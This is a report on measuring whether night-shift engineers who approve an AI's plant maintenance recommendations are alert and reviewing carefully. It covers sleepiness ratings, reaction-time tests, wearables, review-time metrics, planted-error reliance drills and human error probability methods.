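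### Asking how sleepy the reviewer is

The simplest measure is a single question, the Karolinska Sleepiness Scale (KSS), on which people rate themselves from 1 (very alert) to 9 (very sleepy and fighting sleep). Night workers in *Adaptation across consecutive night shifts at 71°N* (2026) filled it in on paper at the start and end of each shift.

Ratings change a lot after a whole night awake. In *Effects of total sleep deprivation on performance*, Piechowski, Kalkoffen and colleagues (2024) found that the average rose from 3.5 after normal sleep to 7.5 after about 24 hours awake. Milder sleep loss is harder to detect this way. Van Dongen's group found that during a run of short nights, ratings level off while performance keeps getting worse.

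Participants in experiments also have no reason to lie about how tired they are. If a rating of 8 meant that the request went to a colleague and a note went in the engineer's file, many engineers would soon start reporting a 6 when they felt like an 8.

Self-ratings can predict some failures when the people giving them have nothing at stake in the answer. Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, had 204 students supervise simulated air traffic for three half-hour periods. Software handled most of the 30 pairs of aircraft heading for a conflict but missed six, which the students had to notice and separate themselves. For half the students, the software resolved conflicts on its own. For the others, it only highlighted aircraft at the same altitude on converging paths, and the student decided which pairs would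 come too close. Every three minutes, the simulation paused and the students rated their fatigue, workload, engagement and trust in the software from 1 to 10.

Students caught fewer of the missed conflicts when they had just rated themselves as more tired than usual. Each point above a student's own average divided the odds of catching the conflict by 1.4. At one point above average, a student who normally catches 75% of them would catch about 68%. A point above the group's average mattered less, dividing the odds by 1.13. Workload was a stronger predictor than fatigue, with each point of workload above a student's own average dividing the odds by 1.75. But the two ratings tended to rise together and the researchers analysed them separately, so the study can't show how much each contributed.

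There are several reasons not to build a readiness check on this result. The software failed by missing a conflict, which is like an AI labelling a failing pump "Normal", whereas a sign-off is meant to catch a wrong recommendation. The ratings were only minutes old when the software failed, and each student gave 30 of them, which no plant would ask for. The findings have also been inconsistent. In an earlier experiment by the same research team, with similar students and the software that acted alone, rising fatigue made the less tired participants respond faster. Griffiths and colleagues did not reproduce that. In their group with the more automated software, fatigue had no detectable effect, although a formal comparison found no evidence that the two groups differed.

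### Timing the reviewer's reactions

The psychomotor vigilance test (PVT) measures reaction time rather than relying on what people report. A counter appears on a screen at random intervals, and the person responds as soon as they see it. In the standard ten-minute version, the intervals last 2 to 10 seconds, and any response slower than 500 milliseconds counts as a lapse. The three-minute version uses intervals of 1 to 4 seconds and counts responses of 355 milliseconds or more as lapses. The score is usually the number of lapses, sometimes with false starts added, or the response speed (the average of 1 ÷ reaction time).

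The test is deliberately dull and needs almost no skill, so people have few ways to make up for being sleepy. In the experiment by Piechowski and colleagues, a night without sleep raised the average number of lapses on the ten-minute version from 1.8 to 9.4 and cut response speed by about 14%.

A plant would probably want the three-minute version of the test, because ten minutes is a long time to hold up an urgent sign-off. But the two versions are not interchangeable, according to *The 3-Minute Psychomotor Vigilance Test Demonstrates Inadequate Convergent Validity* (Antler, Yamazaki and colleagues, 2022). In that study, 83 participants took both versions every two hours while awake, across periods of normal sleep, five nights of four hours in bed, 36 hours without sleep, and several nights of recovery. If both versions measure the same thing, a person's scores on them should rise and fall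 together. The team treated a correlation above 0.70 as adequate, but 48 of the 50 correlations for lapses and 38 of the 50 for response speed were lower.

Agreement on lapses was worst when people were rested, with correlations of 0.13 in one group and zero in the other. This is probably because rested people lapse so rarely that chance accounts for most of the difference between scores. The evidence is mixed, though, since three of four earlier comparisons had judged the short version an acceptable substitute.

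The three-minute test is somewhat less sensitive than the ten-minute version. *Sleepiness and attention in sleep-clinic patients* (2026) cites an average effect 22.7% larger for the longer test, a difference its researchers considered acceptable because the short test cut testing time by 70%. But among their own patients, who were being assessed for sleep apnoea, three-minute scores were not associated with how severe the disorder was or whether it had been treated.

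The most relevant field data come from an American air ambulance company whose mechanics took the test along with its pilots, nurses and paramedics. In *Use of the psychomotor vigilance test*, Mollicone, Kan and colleagues (2023) analysed 95,493 three-minute tests that staff took on tablets at the start and end of shifts and after night flights. A combined total of twelve or more lapses and false starts was a fail. Staff overall failed 2.1% of the tests, and mechanics failed 1.6%.

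Failure was more common after short sleep, but it was still rare. Staff who reported less than four hours of sleep in the previous day failed 4.5% of their tests, compared with 1.5% for those who reported seven to nine hours. Of the failures at the start of a shift, 41% came from people who said they had slept seven hours or more.

Some of those short sleepers may have been fit to work, and some reports of sleep were surely wrong. The company also chose a cut-off that fit adults would seldom reach, so many tired people pass. Five of the nine researchers worked for the firm that sells the test. The study did not record mistakes at work. It shows that scores move in the expected direction across thousands of shifts, but not that the test can clear one person for one decision.

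The timing of the test matters too. Staff failed 2.0% of tests at the start of a shift and 3.7% of mid-shift tests, most of which followed night flights. In *The evaluation of cEEGrids for fatigue detection in aviation*, people who had slept about five hours reacted as quickly as usual in the morning and slowed down only in the afternoon. A pass at 10 p.m. is therefore weak evidence that a reviewer will be alert for a sign-off at 4:30 a.m. A plant that uses the PVT should give it when the sign-off request arrives.

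### Eyes, brain and heart

Sensors could detect fatigue without requiring the reviewer to take a test. The best-known eye measure is PERCLOS, the percentage of time that the eyelids cover at least 80% of the pupil, usually measured over a minute or more. An infrared camera films the face, and software estimates how far the lids have dropped. Ordinary blinks are too short to affect the score much, but slow closures raise it quickly.

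Trucking and mining companies use these cameras in cabs, where the driver sits in a fixed seat and faces forward. A reviewer turns between screens or looks down at a phone, which lowers the eyelids even when the reviewer is alert, and reflections from glasses can hide the pupils. Drooping eyelids are also a late sign of fatigue, and a tired reviewer can misread a frequency spectrum before they appear.

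Brain recordings should give earlier warning. Electrodes on the scalp pick up slow rhythms that strengthen as a person becomes drowsy, and software converts their strength into a score. *Occupational and Driving Challenges Within Sleep Medicine* (2025) rates these recordings as the most comprehensive source of information on alertness, but impractical for continuous use on shift. The aviation study used cEEGrids, which are less cumbersome electrodes worn around the ear. Talking, chewing and moving the head still disturb the recordings, and the software usually needs calibrating for each wearer because brain rhythms differ between people. There seems to be no published figure for how well any of these systems would recognise fatigue in a maintenance reviewer it had never recorded.

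Heart signals are the easiest to collect, because many people already wear a suitable watch. A test on working air traffic controllers shows how hard these signals are to interpret. *Wearable Sensor Fusion for Psychophysiological Arousal Recognition in Air Traffic Control* (Aich, El Aoufi and Moussa, October 2026) reported on 38 controllers before and after a live shift and 13 trainees before and after simulator sessions. For about two minutes each time, a Garmin watch recorded heart rate, heart rate variability (how much the gap between beats varies), breathing rate, blood oxygen and Garmin's own stress score.

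The team trained five kinds of machine-learning model to tell readings taken before work from readings taken after it. Some did well within the group they were trained on, but when the team trained each model on one group and tested it on the other, all five failed in at least one direction. This was a demanding test because the two groups differed in age, experience and task as well as setting. However, a plant that buys a monitoring system trained on somebody else's staff would face much the same problem.

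A simpler index, which needs no training on examples of tired people, still separated "before" from "after" when the team applied the weights from one group to the other. It converts each reading to a risk value between 0 and 1, based on where the reading falls in the group's usual range, and gives more weight to readings that vary more between measurements. But a faster heart rate raises the risk score, and people's heart rates fell over the session, so their scores were lower after work than before. Aich and colleagues interpret the lower scores as a sign of disengagement during monotonous work, and expect the index to rise when people are overloaded. A plant would therefore have to know whether its reviewer was bored or overloaded before it could tell whether a high or a low score was bad.

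People who have just finished work are not necessarily tired, let alone likely to make a mistake, and the study did not measure mistakes. The index was correlated with PVT times among the trainees (0.63) but not among the controllers at work (−0.12). The watch's stress score, one of the index's five readings, was also nearly redundant because it rose and fell almost exactly with heart rate.

The PVT did no better in this study. Only 33% to 55% of participants' scores moved in the expected direction over a session. Nobody knows how many participants had really become less alert, so these figures aren't an error rate, but they are a reason not to rely on one three-minute test of one person.

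A wristband can also supply the sleep record that schedule-based models usually lack. In the sonar experiment, Smith and colleagues gave participants a band that infers sleep times from movement and feeds them into the SAFTE model. This is more objective than a sleep diary, although lying still can look like sleep. A night awake would probably have put most participants below 70, the model's warning level, yet they did not accept more wrong suggestions from the software.

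Newer systems combine many of these inputs. Kucherenko (2026), in *A predictive decision-support framework for monitoring navigator functional states using psychophysiological modeling*, models a ship navigator's daily rhythm, accumulated fatigue and stress together, using data from a simulator and from real voyages. Combining signals can help when they fail for different reasons, as a camera and a wristband might, but it can't fix a poor definition of fatigue in the training data. *Deep Learning-Based Fatigue Monitoring in Natural Environments* (2025) notes that most earlier studies of wearables deliberately exhausted people with long, heavy tasks, so the accuracy they reported may not carry over to the milder fatigue of an ordinary day.

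More field evidence may come from small trials funded by the US National Safety Council. It is paying employers up to $20,000 each, from a total fund of $60,000, to try out fatigue detection, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *NSC Awards Grants to Advance Workplace Fatigue Prevention Technologies* (2026).

### Whether slow reactions mean bad decisions

Even a perfect measure of sleepiness would be useful to a plant only if sleepier reviewers made worse decisions. Two experiments on spacecraft tasks had different results on the link between the psychomotor vigilance test (PVT) and complex work.

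*Performance on the Robotics On-Board Trainer (ROBoT-r) Spaceflight Simulation* (Wong, Pradhan and colleagues, 2020) describes a study in which nine people stayed awake for 28 hours and repeatedly used a NASA trainer in which astronauts practise catching a moving spacecraft with a robotic arm. Each session had 12 attempts of up to 99 seconds each, followed by a five-minute psychomotor vigilance test (PVT). PVT results got worse through the night, as expected, but the participants got better at catching the spacecraft. They lined up the arm more accurately, finished sooner and succeeded more often.

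No PVT score correlated with any measure of performance on the trainer. The only significant correlation was the opposite of the expected one, with people catching the spacecraft slightly more often when they felt sleepier. Practice is the obvious explanation, because the participants had done only five training sessions beforehand and were still learning, so both their skill and their sleepiness increased as the night went on. With nine people and no rested comparison group, the study can't show that sleep loss did no harm. It does show that a person's work can improve on the same night that they fail the PVT.

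The docking experiment by Piechowski and colleagues was larger and better controlled. Its 62 participants steered a simulated spacecraft to a space station, once after eight hours in bed and once after a night awake. Half did the sleepless session first. Average accuracy, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.78 to 0.74. The whole decline came from the two hardest levels, which required a complete docking manoeuvre. On easier levels, where people practised only parts of it, sleep loss made no significant difference.

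People whose PVT responses slowed more after the night awake also lost more docking accuracy. This is the best evidence here that PVT results are related to performance on complex work, but the connection was weak. Adding the PVT to the statistical model raised the share of variation in accuracy it explained from 65% to 66%. The link was significant only for response speed. It fell just short of significance for lapses, which are most of what the air ambulance company counts. Piechowski and colleagues conclude that the PVT is useful as a first warning but not sufficient to predict performance on the job.

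How well a fatigue test predicts performance probably depends heavily on how closely the job resembles the test. Basner and Rubinstein (2011), in *Fitness for duty*, had 36 people search simulated luggage for threats over four days in a laboratory, and the three-minute PVT predicted how much their performance declined with fatigue. Searching one bag after another depends heavily on sustained attention, which is what the PVT measures. Approving the fortieth routine inspection of the night is fairly similar, but working out whether a bearing or a speed change caused a vibration is much less like the test. In the Berlin simulator, the students who noticed that the diagnosis was wrong had slightly slower PVT responses than those who missed it.

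Wong and colleagues suggest building a small reaction task into the job, so that a system could collect scores without interrupting anyone. In a control room, the system could time how long an operator takes to acknowledge a routine message. Judging by the Berlin students' side task, this would detect fatigue but also flag people who were diagnosing faults well.

### What it means when a test flags someone

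Even a fairly accurate test flags many unimpaired reviewers. Sensitivity is the share of impaired reviewers that a test flags, and specificity is the share of unimpaired reviewers that it passes. Suppose 10% of reviewers are impaired when a request reaches them, and a test has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, which would be optimistic for anything described above.

Out of 1,000 sign-offs, 100 come from impaired reviewers, and the test flags 80 of them. The other 900 come from unimpaired reviewers, and the test wrongly flags 90. So it flags 170 in total, of which 80, or 47%, are right. As a formula, with p for the share of reviewers who are impaired:

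share of flags that are right = (sensitivity × p) ÷ (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p))

A flagged reviewer is slightly more likely to be fit than impaired, and the test passes one impaired reviewer in five. The results are quite different on a night shift, when more reviewers are impaired.

| Reviewers who are impaired | Flagged, per 1,000 sign-offs | Flagged reviewers who are impaired | Passed reviewers who are impaired |
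|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (day shift) | 170 | 47% | 2% |
| 30% (night shift) | 310 | 77% | 9% |
| 50% (end of a run of nights) | 450 | 89% | 18% |

The shares in the first column are invented, but the pattern holds whatever they are. A flag is more likely to be right at night, and a pass is more likely to be wrong. The plant also gets far more flags at night, when it has the fewest people to take over.

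Changing the cut-off can reduce either missed impairment or false alarms, but only by increasing the other. At the air ambulance company, 4.6% of tests had 8 to 11 errors, a range that Mollicone and colleagues compare to being awake for more than 16 hours. Failing those tests as well would catch more impaired staff but raise the failure rate from 2.1% to 6.7%.

Another option is to retest flagged reviewers and hold the sign-off only if they fail twice. If 10% of reviewers were impaired and the two results were independent, 88% of those who failed both tests would be impaired, but retesting would raise the share of impaired reviewers missed from 20% to 36%. The results wouldn't be independent, though, since someone with naturally slow reactions will tend to fail both times.

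Catching an impaired reviewer also does not always prevent a wrong approval. Suppose one recommendation in five is wrong, and impaired reviewers approve 33% of the wrong ones while everyone else approves 20%, as in the earlier example based on railway accidents. On the night shift in the table, the plant would hold up 310 sign-offs and pass them to unimpaired colleagues, which would prevent about six wrong approvals.

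### Comparing reviewers with their own normal results

A fixed cut-off treats naturally slow people as tired and can miss a decline in fast ones. One reviewer might usually make 2 errors on the three-minute PVT but make 9 tonight, while another usually makes 10 and makes 12 tonight. A cut-off that fails anyone with 12 or more errors would pass the first reviewer and fail the second, although the first has changed more. A personal limit of, say, five errors above normal would reverse both results.

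The evidence generally favours personal baselines. In the air-traffic experiment, being more tired than usual predicted missed conflicts better than being more tired than other people. The link in the docking experiment came from comparing each person's PVT speed after a night awake with their own rested speed. When Aich and colleagues added age, caffeine and the previous night's sleep to their index, age alone took 53% of the weight among the trainees. Age doesn't change during a shift, so a system like that would mostly sort reviewers by age.

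But early tests can distort a baseline, because people do badly while the test is new to them. Staff at the air ambulance company failed 10.6% of their first two tests, five times the overall rate, and the researchers discarded those results. A plant that included such results in its baseline would set everyone's limit too generously. The NASA trainer shows that five practice sessions may not be enough for a more complicated task, and a plant that used such a task as its check could mistake learning for alertness.

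A reviewer's baseline has to come from days when they are rested. An engineer who takes the baseline tests during a week on call will have a tired baseline, and later tiredness will look normal. A rolling average has the same weakness, because it drifts downwards when someone is short of sleep for months. It would be safer to use a person's best rested results as the standard, together with an absolute limit for everyone. The limit is needed because a reviewer who makes 10 errors on a normal day may simply be slow, but might also have an untreated sleep disorder.

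Reviewers can also set a slow baseline on purpose. Someone who taps a little late during the first tests might record 8 errors instead of 2. With a margin of five, their personal limit rises from 7 to 13, so 9 errors on a bad night would now pass. Athletes have done the same on the baseline tests that doctors use to check for concussion after a blow to the head. A plant could look for baselines that are unusually slow for the person's age, or for later scores that are much better than the baseline, but neither proves intent.

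A good result on a reaction-time test is much harder to fake on the night than a bad one, because nobody can react faster than they are able to, and guessing early produces false starts, which count as errors. Failing on purpose is easy, and an engineer who would rather not be responsible for a reactor at 4:30 in the morning has a reason to do it. If the reviewer takes the test on a phone at home, somebody else could take it for them.

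For that engineer, it isn't even clear what the baseline should be. If it comes from tests taken on a rested afternoon, almost anyone who has just woken up will look impaired, and the check would delay nearly every call-out. The engineer may look normal against a baseline of tests taken straight after waking, because sleep inertia has lowered those scores too.

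## Measuring how carefully a recommendation was reviewed

An alert reviewer can still approve a recommendation without reading it, and a test of alertness won't reveal that. A plant could measure the review instead of the person. Approval software can easily record how long a reviewer spent on a request and which charts they opened. A more direct method is to deliberately insert wrong recommendations and count how many the reviewer catches, but this takes more work and carries some risk.

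### Time spent on the case

Review time is hard to interpret unless the plant also knows how difficult the case was. A pump vibrating at 25 g justifies a quick approval, while the ambiguous readings from the invented pump might need most of the 20 to 30 minutes that practitioners allow for a manual review. Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for review times that fall while the approval rate stays the same, or that don't rise when cases get more complex.

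Average review time can hide whether a reviewer spends longer on complex requests. If eight in ten requests are simple, a reviewer who spends 2 minutes on each simple request and 12 on each complex one has the same 4-minute average as a reviewer who spends 4 minutes on every request.

The plant needs a rating of each case's complexity that doesn't come from the AI. If the AI misdiagnoses a change of speed as a worn bearing with 90% confidence, it will probably also rate the case as easy, and a hasty approval will look normal. The time several reviewers took on similar past cases would be a better guide.

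A very short review time can show that a recommendation was not reviewed carefully, because nobody can compare a six-week trend with a control log in eight seconds. A long review time does not prove that the review was careful, since the engineer may have fallen asleep with the request open. A tired engineer may also take longer either to be more careful or because they are thinking more slowly.

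Mitchell and colleagues warn that all such measures are subject to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being useful once it becomes a target. If the software required at least two minutes per request, some reviewers would open the request and do something else until the time had passed.

### Evidence opened

The second measure is a fraction:

evidence opened = necessary items the reviewer opened ÷ all necessary items

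For the invented pump, the necessary items might be the vibration trend, the frequency spectrum, the control log and the repair history. An engineer who opens only the trend and the repair history scores 50%.

The Berlin researchers knew which readings were necessary because they had programmed the faults. A plant has to list the necessary readings in advance for each type of recommendation, and the list will sometimes be wrong. If a damaged cable is causing the odd signal, the best evidence is a reading from a handheld meter, which may never reach the log. An engineer who phones the night operator for that reading and opens nothing on the screen would score zero, despite having done the most useful check.

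A low score is still a good reason to question an approval, because the Berlin experiments linked incomplete checking to commission errors. A high score is much less informative, since a reviewer can open every page without taking it in, as some students in those experiments did.

Asking about the evidence might catch some reviewers who do this. Mitchell and colleagues propose short prompts at high-stakes moments, such as asking reviewers what evidence would change their minds. A question with a checkable answer might work better. For example, the software could ask for the frequency of the largest peak in the spectrum. Someone who had only glanced at the chart probably couldn't answer. A correct answer would show that the reviewer had read the chart, though not that they had understood it.

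### What the logs of a simulated plant predicted

*Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) tested whether ordinary control-room logs could predict who would respond correctly to an alarm. Ninety-two people, mostly master's students in chemical engineering, ran a simulated plant that makes formaldehyde from methanol, and the analysis covered 87 of them.

The researchers divided the participants into four groups. The first had paper procedures and no help with sorting alarms. The second had a system that prioritised alarms. The third had prioritised alarms and on-screen procedures. The fourth had both of these and an AI aid that detected the fault early, explained its likely consequences and gave a shortened list of recovery steps for the situation.

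Each participant faced three faults. In the easiest, the automatic pressure control on a tank failed and the participant had to adjust the nitrogen supply by hand. In the next, the main nitrogen supply failed and the backup was slow to start. In the hardest, a cooling fault could have overheated the reactor during a flood of alarms, and the participant had to keep the temperature under control for 18 minutes.

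The team then used two statistical models to classify each attempt as a success or a failure from the logs. The better one, a Bayesian network, classified 89.5% of attempts correctly and identified 77.8% of the failures. The other, a logistic regression, classified 86% correctly and identified 71% of the failures. These figures are less impressive than they look, because about 72% of attempts succeeded and a model that always predicted success would have been right that often.

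The number of alarms and the choice of fault predicted the outcome best, scoring 0.26 and 0.20 on the network's measure of how much each variable reduced uncertainty. The participants' actions were much less predictive: the number of alarms they acknowledged scored 0.08, the number of process displays they opened 0.05, and their response time, roughly the time until the decisive adjustment, 0.04. Their reaction time, meaning how quickly they first took manual control, had no predictive value. The models' predictions therefore depended mostly on how difficult the situation was rather than on how careless the participant was.

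Even the best predictors may not give much warning. An operator who makes a wrong adjustment can set off more alarms, so a high alarm count may result from the error. In the hardest scenario, the response time was the time of the last action before the temperature spiked, so an operator who kept the reactor stable for longer could have a longer response time. The logs also covered the whole of each attempt, but a check on a sign-off has to work before the outcome is known.

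A count of pages opened is hard to interpret, as the results for displays show. Amazu and colleagues regard opening many displays as a possible sign of confusion, because the task needed only one. But in their regression with all variables included, people who opened more displays failed less often.

The AI aid helped people react and recover faster in the two easier scenarios, compared with the group that had everything except the AI. In the easiest scenario, AI users also opened fewer procedures. They did not fail significantly less often in any scenario. In the hardest, the only significant difference was that they acknowledged more alarms, and the two models gave conflicting results on whether the AI had helped.

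| Support in the hardest scenario | Estimated success, Bayesian network | Estimated success, regression |
|---|---|---|
| Paper procedures only | 22% | 31% |
| Prioritised alarms, paper procedures | 52% | 38% |
| Prioritised alarms, on-screen procedures | 36% | 43% |
| Prioritised alarms, on-screen procedures and AI | 31% | 45% |

The AI group ranks third in one column and first in the other, so the experiment doesn't settle the question. Alarm prioritisation was the only added support that significantly reduced failures, and it did so in the hardest scenario.

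If a plant had measured care by counting the procedures operators opened, it would have rated the AI users in the easiest scenario as less careful, although they recovered faster. They had less need to look up the procedure because the AI had already given them the steps. That was harmless as long as the steps were right. Amazu and colleagues don't describe giving anyone deliberately wrong advice, so we can't tell from their results whether these users would have noticed a mistake.

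### Reliance drills

The obvious way to measure how carefully people review an AI's recommendations is to make some of them wrong on purpose. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) proposes doing this at work. In a reliance drill, an investigator secretly worsens the AI's advice, and users pass if they reject the mistake.

Hunter and colleagues call people over-reliant when they follow AI advice on a problem they would have solved better alone. A planted error therefore tests for over-reliance only if the reviewer could catch it without the AI. If an engineer can't read a frequency spectrum, failing a drill that depends on one shows a lack of competence rather than too much trust in the AI.

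An investigator can introduce errors into the advice by hand or instruct a language model to mislead. When Hunter and colleagues told GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, to give a convincing false answer, it attributed a heart sound to the wrong disorder. Without that instruction, it usually named the right disorder.

In the invented plant, a drill might pair readings from a day when an operator changed the pump's speed with a recommendation to replace the bearing. If the reviewer approved it, the software would block the work order and explain the mistake. Hunter and colleagues would begin with a warning, send people who kept failing to a training course, and consider changing the work itself if many people failed. They compare these drills to the fake phishing emails that companies send to their own staff.

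They describe a planned trial with about 150 medical students but offer no results. Anthropic's test of permission requests, which swapped in a dangerous command partway through a session, was much like a single drill given to a thousand people. It was good at revealing approval fatigue across the group, but one command per person gives little information about any individual.

### Planted threats in airport baggage

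Airports have used a similar method, threat image projection, for more than twenty years. It adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a real passenger's bag. Schwaninger and Wales, in *One year later*, trace its principles to the psychologist Donald Broadbent's 1964 discussion of radar monitoring and industrial inspection.

Airports typically insert a fake threat into the images of 1% to 4% of bags. A screener who sees something suspicious presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether the threat was fake. If it was, the screener inspects the image again without it. Otherwise, staff examine the bag.

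The best evidence on the scores comes from *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, in which Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed 1.2 million planted threats seen by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They compared the scores with almost 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners caught 79% of these items on average. Those who scored one standard deviation higher on the planted threats had nearly 50% higher odds of catching an item, which would take a typical screener from 79% to about 85%.

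So the scores reflect real skill, at least at that airport. An earlier study that Buser and colleagues cite found a moderate link in one set of data and none in another. The scores also overstate performance, because screeners caught a larger share of the planted items than of the items in the covert tests. A facility that tests its reviewers with planted errors should likewise expect them to miss a larger share of real errors.

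Planted test items that are too easy can make the scores almost useless for comparing people. Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*, correlated each screener's scores on odd and even days. For 333 screeners of cabin bags, who caught nearly all of the planted threats, the correlation was only 0.33 after seven months. For 74 screeners of checked bags, who saw harder images, it was 0.70 after one month and above 0.9 after six months.

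The checked-bag system also showed test images of harmless bags, which let it measure false alarms. Maintenance drills would need an equivalent, such as past recommendations that later proved correct. Otherwise, a reviewer who rejected everything would get a perfect score.

None of these results shows that planting threats makes screeners better at finding real ones. Airports hope it does, because people miss targets more often when they are rare, and planted threats make targets less rare and give screeners regular feedback. The Berlin students who had seen the aid fail were less likely to follow it later, which makes this hope reasonable but doesn't replace a trial of planted threats.

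### How many planted errors it takes

A perfect record on a few drills leaves a lot of doubt. If a reviewer's true miss rate is p, the chance of catching n planted errors in a row is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on the miss rate is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3 ÷ n when n is large

For 30 planted errors this gives 9.5%. A reviewer who has caught all 30 could still be approving almost one wrong recommendation in ten.

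| Planted errors, all caught | 95% upper bound on the miss rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

If the reviewer misses three of the 30 planted errors, the 95% confidence interval for the miss rate runs from about 2% to 27%, so the reviewer could be excellent or poor. These figures are valid only if planted errors are as hard to catch as real ones, and the airport results suggest that planted errors are easier to catch.

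Collecting even 30 results can take years if a reviewer handles few requests. An engineer who receives three requests a week sees about 156 a year. If 3% of them were planted, about the rate at Buser's airport, reaching 30 would take more than six years. At the rate of one in a thousand that Hunter and colleagues suggest for doctors' emails, the engineer would see about one planted request in that time. At the 3% rate, a control-room reviewer who handles 20 requests a shift for 200 shifts a year would see 30 planted requests in three months.

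Ranking reviewers against each other takes more data still. A score's reliability is the share of the variation between people that reflects real differences in skill rather than chance. Buser and colleagues found that, averaged over the four years, a screener needed 125 plants to reach a reliability of 0.7, 214 to reach 0.8 and 481 to reach 0.9. They recommend at least 0.8 if the score has consequences for the person.

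The Spearman–Brown formula, which fitted their data well, predicts how reliability changes when the number of plants is multiplied by k:

new reliability = k × old reliability ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × old reliability)

Reducing the number of planted items from 125 to 30 gives k = 0.24 and lowers reliability from 0.7 to about 0.36. Nearly two-thirds of the variation between reviewers' scores would then be due to chance. The figures come from baggage screening, so they're only a rough guide to maintenance.

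A planted error is even less use for clearing one sign-off tonight. Suppose, as in the earlier invented example, that 30% of night-shift reviewers are impaired, and that impaired reviewers approve 33% of wrong recommendations while the others approve 20%. The software plants one error just before the real request arrives. If the reviewer catches it, the chance that this person is impaired becomes:

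0.3 × 0.67 ÷ (0.3 × 0.67 + 0.7 × 0.80) = 26%

Catching the planted error lowers the estimated probability that the reviewer is impaired from 30% to 26%. Missing it raises the estimate to 41%, so the reviewer is still more likely to be fit than impaired. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a missed error could trigger a break or a change of task. Because a break does little harm, this weak evidence is enough to justify one, but it isn't enough to justify blaming the reviewer.

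Drills are better suited to comparing shifts, because the plant can pool results from many people. CASRA (2018), a Swiss centre for research on security screening, describes a study that pooled planted-threat data and found that detection fell after ten minutes when the workload was high. A plant would need about 180 planted errors on each shift to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the miss rate from 20% by day to 33% at night. If 3% of requests contained planted errors, that would take 6,000 night-time requests. A large company could collect that many across its sites in a few months, but a single small plant probably couldn't.

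### When a drill goes wrong

The most serious danger is that somebody carries out the planted recommendation. Hunter and colleagues suggest having the software block the action during a drill, just as an email system could refuse to send a doctor's altered message. In a plant, blocking the work order may not be enough, because before pressing "approve" the engineer might phone the control room and have the operator switch pumps.

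The software can also fail. In April 2006, a screener at Atlanta's airport saw a test image of what looked like a bomb on an X-ray. According to AviationPros' *Glitch Caused Atlanta Airport Shutdown*, the screener pressed the button that should have identified the image as a test, but nothing happened. Officials closed the security checkpoints for two hours, and arriving flights were delayed by at least 90 minutes. The security expert Bruce Schneier (2006) adds in *Software Failure Causes Airport Evacuation* that staff searched the bags by hand and found nothing.

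Some decisions are too dangerous for live drills. Hunter and colleagues would confine drills for nuclear command to a training environment, and would let some doctors suspend drills when the risk is too high. Drills involving a reactor's cooling pump probably belong in a training environment too. Using recorded cases there would be safer than live drills, but reviewers who know they're in training may check more carefully than they would at work.

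Drills can also damage trust. People may become anxious about being tricked, reject good advice or turn to AI tools that the employer doesn't monitor. Hunter and colleagues recommend debriefing users after each drill to limit these effects. A plant should also watch the false rejection rate, in case the drills make reviewers suspect every recommendation.

A subtler problem arises when the only errors people ever see are planted. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners may assume a bag is safe once they learn from the system that nothing in it was planted. Similarly, an engineer who doubts a recommendation and then finds out that it isn't a drill might conclude that the AI is right. Airports use covert tests with real objects partly to prevent this.

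Reviewers may also learn to recognize planted items. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners rated 600 images with planted threats. They judged about 34% unrealistic, either because the threat sat at an odd angle or passed through another object, or because it was somewhere a terrorist would not hide it. The figure was 65% when the system put the threat among loose items in a tray, but only 8% when it put the threat in a bag. Screeners who learn to look for such oddities could improve their scores without getting better at finding real threats.

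Familiarity has the same effect. Scores at Buser's airport rose over the four years, and the researchers couldn't tell how much of the rise came from better screening and how much from seeing the same images again. The airport had about 1,000 images for each type of machine and replaced at least 10% of them every year. A maintenance team would struggle to match that. The most realistic planted errors would be the AI's own past mistakes, but there may be only a few dozen, and the engineers who dealt with those mistakes will remember them.

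On-call staff are the hardest to drill. A realistic drill for the engineer in the hypothetical plant would have to wake them at 4:30 a.m., and the lost sleep could make them worse at judging the next real request.

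## Deciding whether to accept the sign-off, wait or bring in someone else

Deciding whether to accept a sign-off at 4:30 a.m. takes more than an accurate estimate of the operator's readiness. The decision also depends on how much fatigue raises the miss rate, how serious a wrong approval would be, and what could happen to the pump during a delay. The arithmetic is simple, but most of the inputs are guesses.

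### Turning fatigue into an error probability

For decades, nuclear safety analysts have estimated human error probabilities, meaning the chance that a person fails at a defined task under stated conditions. A widely used American method, SPAR-H (Standardized Plant Analysis Risk-Human Reliability Analysis), starts from a standard probability and multiplies it by eight factors, including complexity, available time and fitness for duty. Course slides from Idaho National Laboratory give the starting probability as 1 in 100 for a diagnosis and 1 in 1,000 for an action. A highly complex diagnosis, for example, has a multiplier of 5, which raises the probability of failure to 1 in 20.

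The multipliers usually quoted for fitness for duty are 1 for someone in normal condition and 5 for someone with degraded fitness, which includes fatigue. If the person is unfit, the method treats failure as certain. Using these multipliers, a rested engineer would get a diagnosis wrong 1% of the time and a tired one 5%.

Those percentages are far below the commission error rates in two of the Berlin experiments, where 43% and 20% of rested students who had not seen the aid fail followed its wrong diagnosis. SPAR-H's 1% covers diagnosis in general, whereas a miss rate covers only the cases in which a usually reliable aid has just given the wrong answer. Multiplying a miss rate of 40% by 5 would give 200%, which is impossible. SPAR-H has a correction that keeps the result below 100%, meant for tasks with three or more adverse factors:

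corrected probability = (multiplier × p) ÷ ((multiplier − 1) × p + 1)

With p at 40% and a multiplier of 5, the result is 77%, a much larger effect than the evidence on fatigue supports. Accidents were 65% more common than expected among the most tired locomotive crews, and the miss rate did not clearly rise among navy personnel who searched sonar images after a night awake.

The three levels are also coarse. An engineer who has been awake for 17 hours and one who has been awake for 30 both get a multiplier of 5, unless the analyst judges the second unfit, which raises the probability of failure to 100%. A fatigue model's minute-by-minute scores do not map naturally onto three levels.

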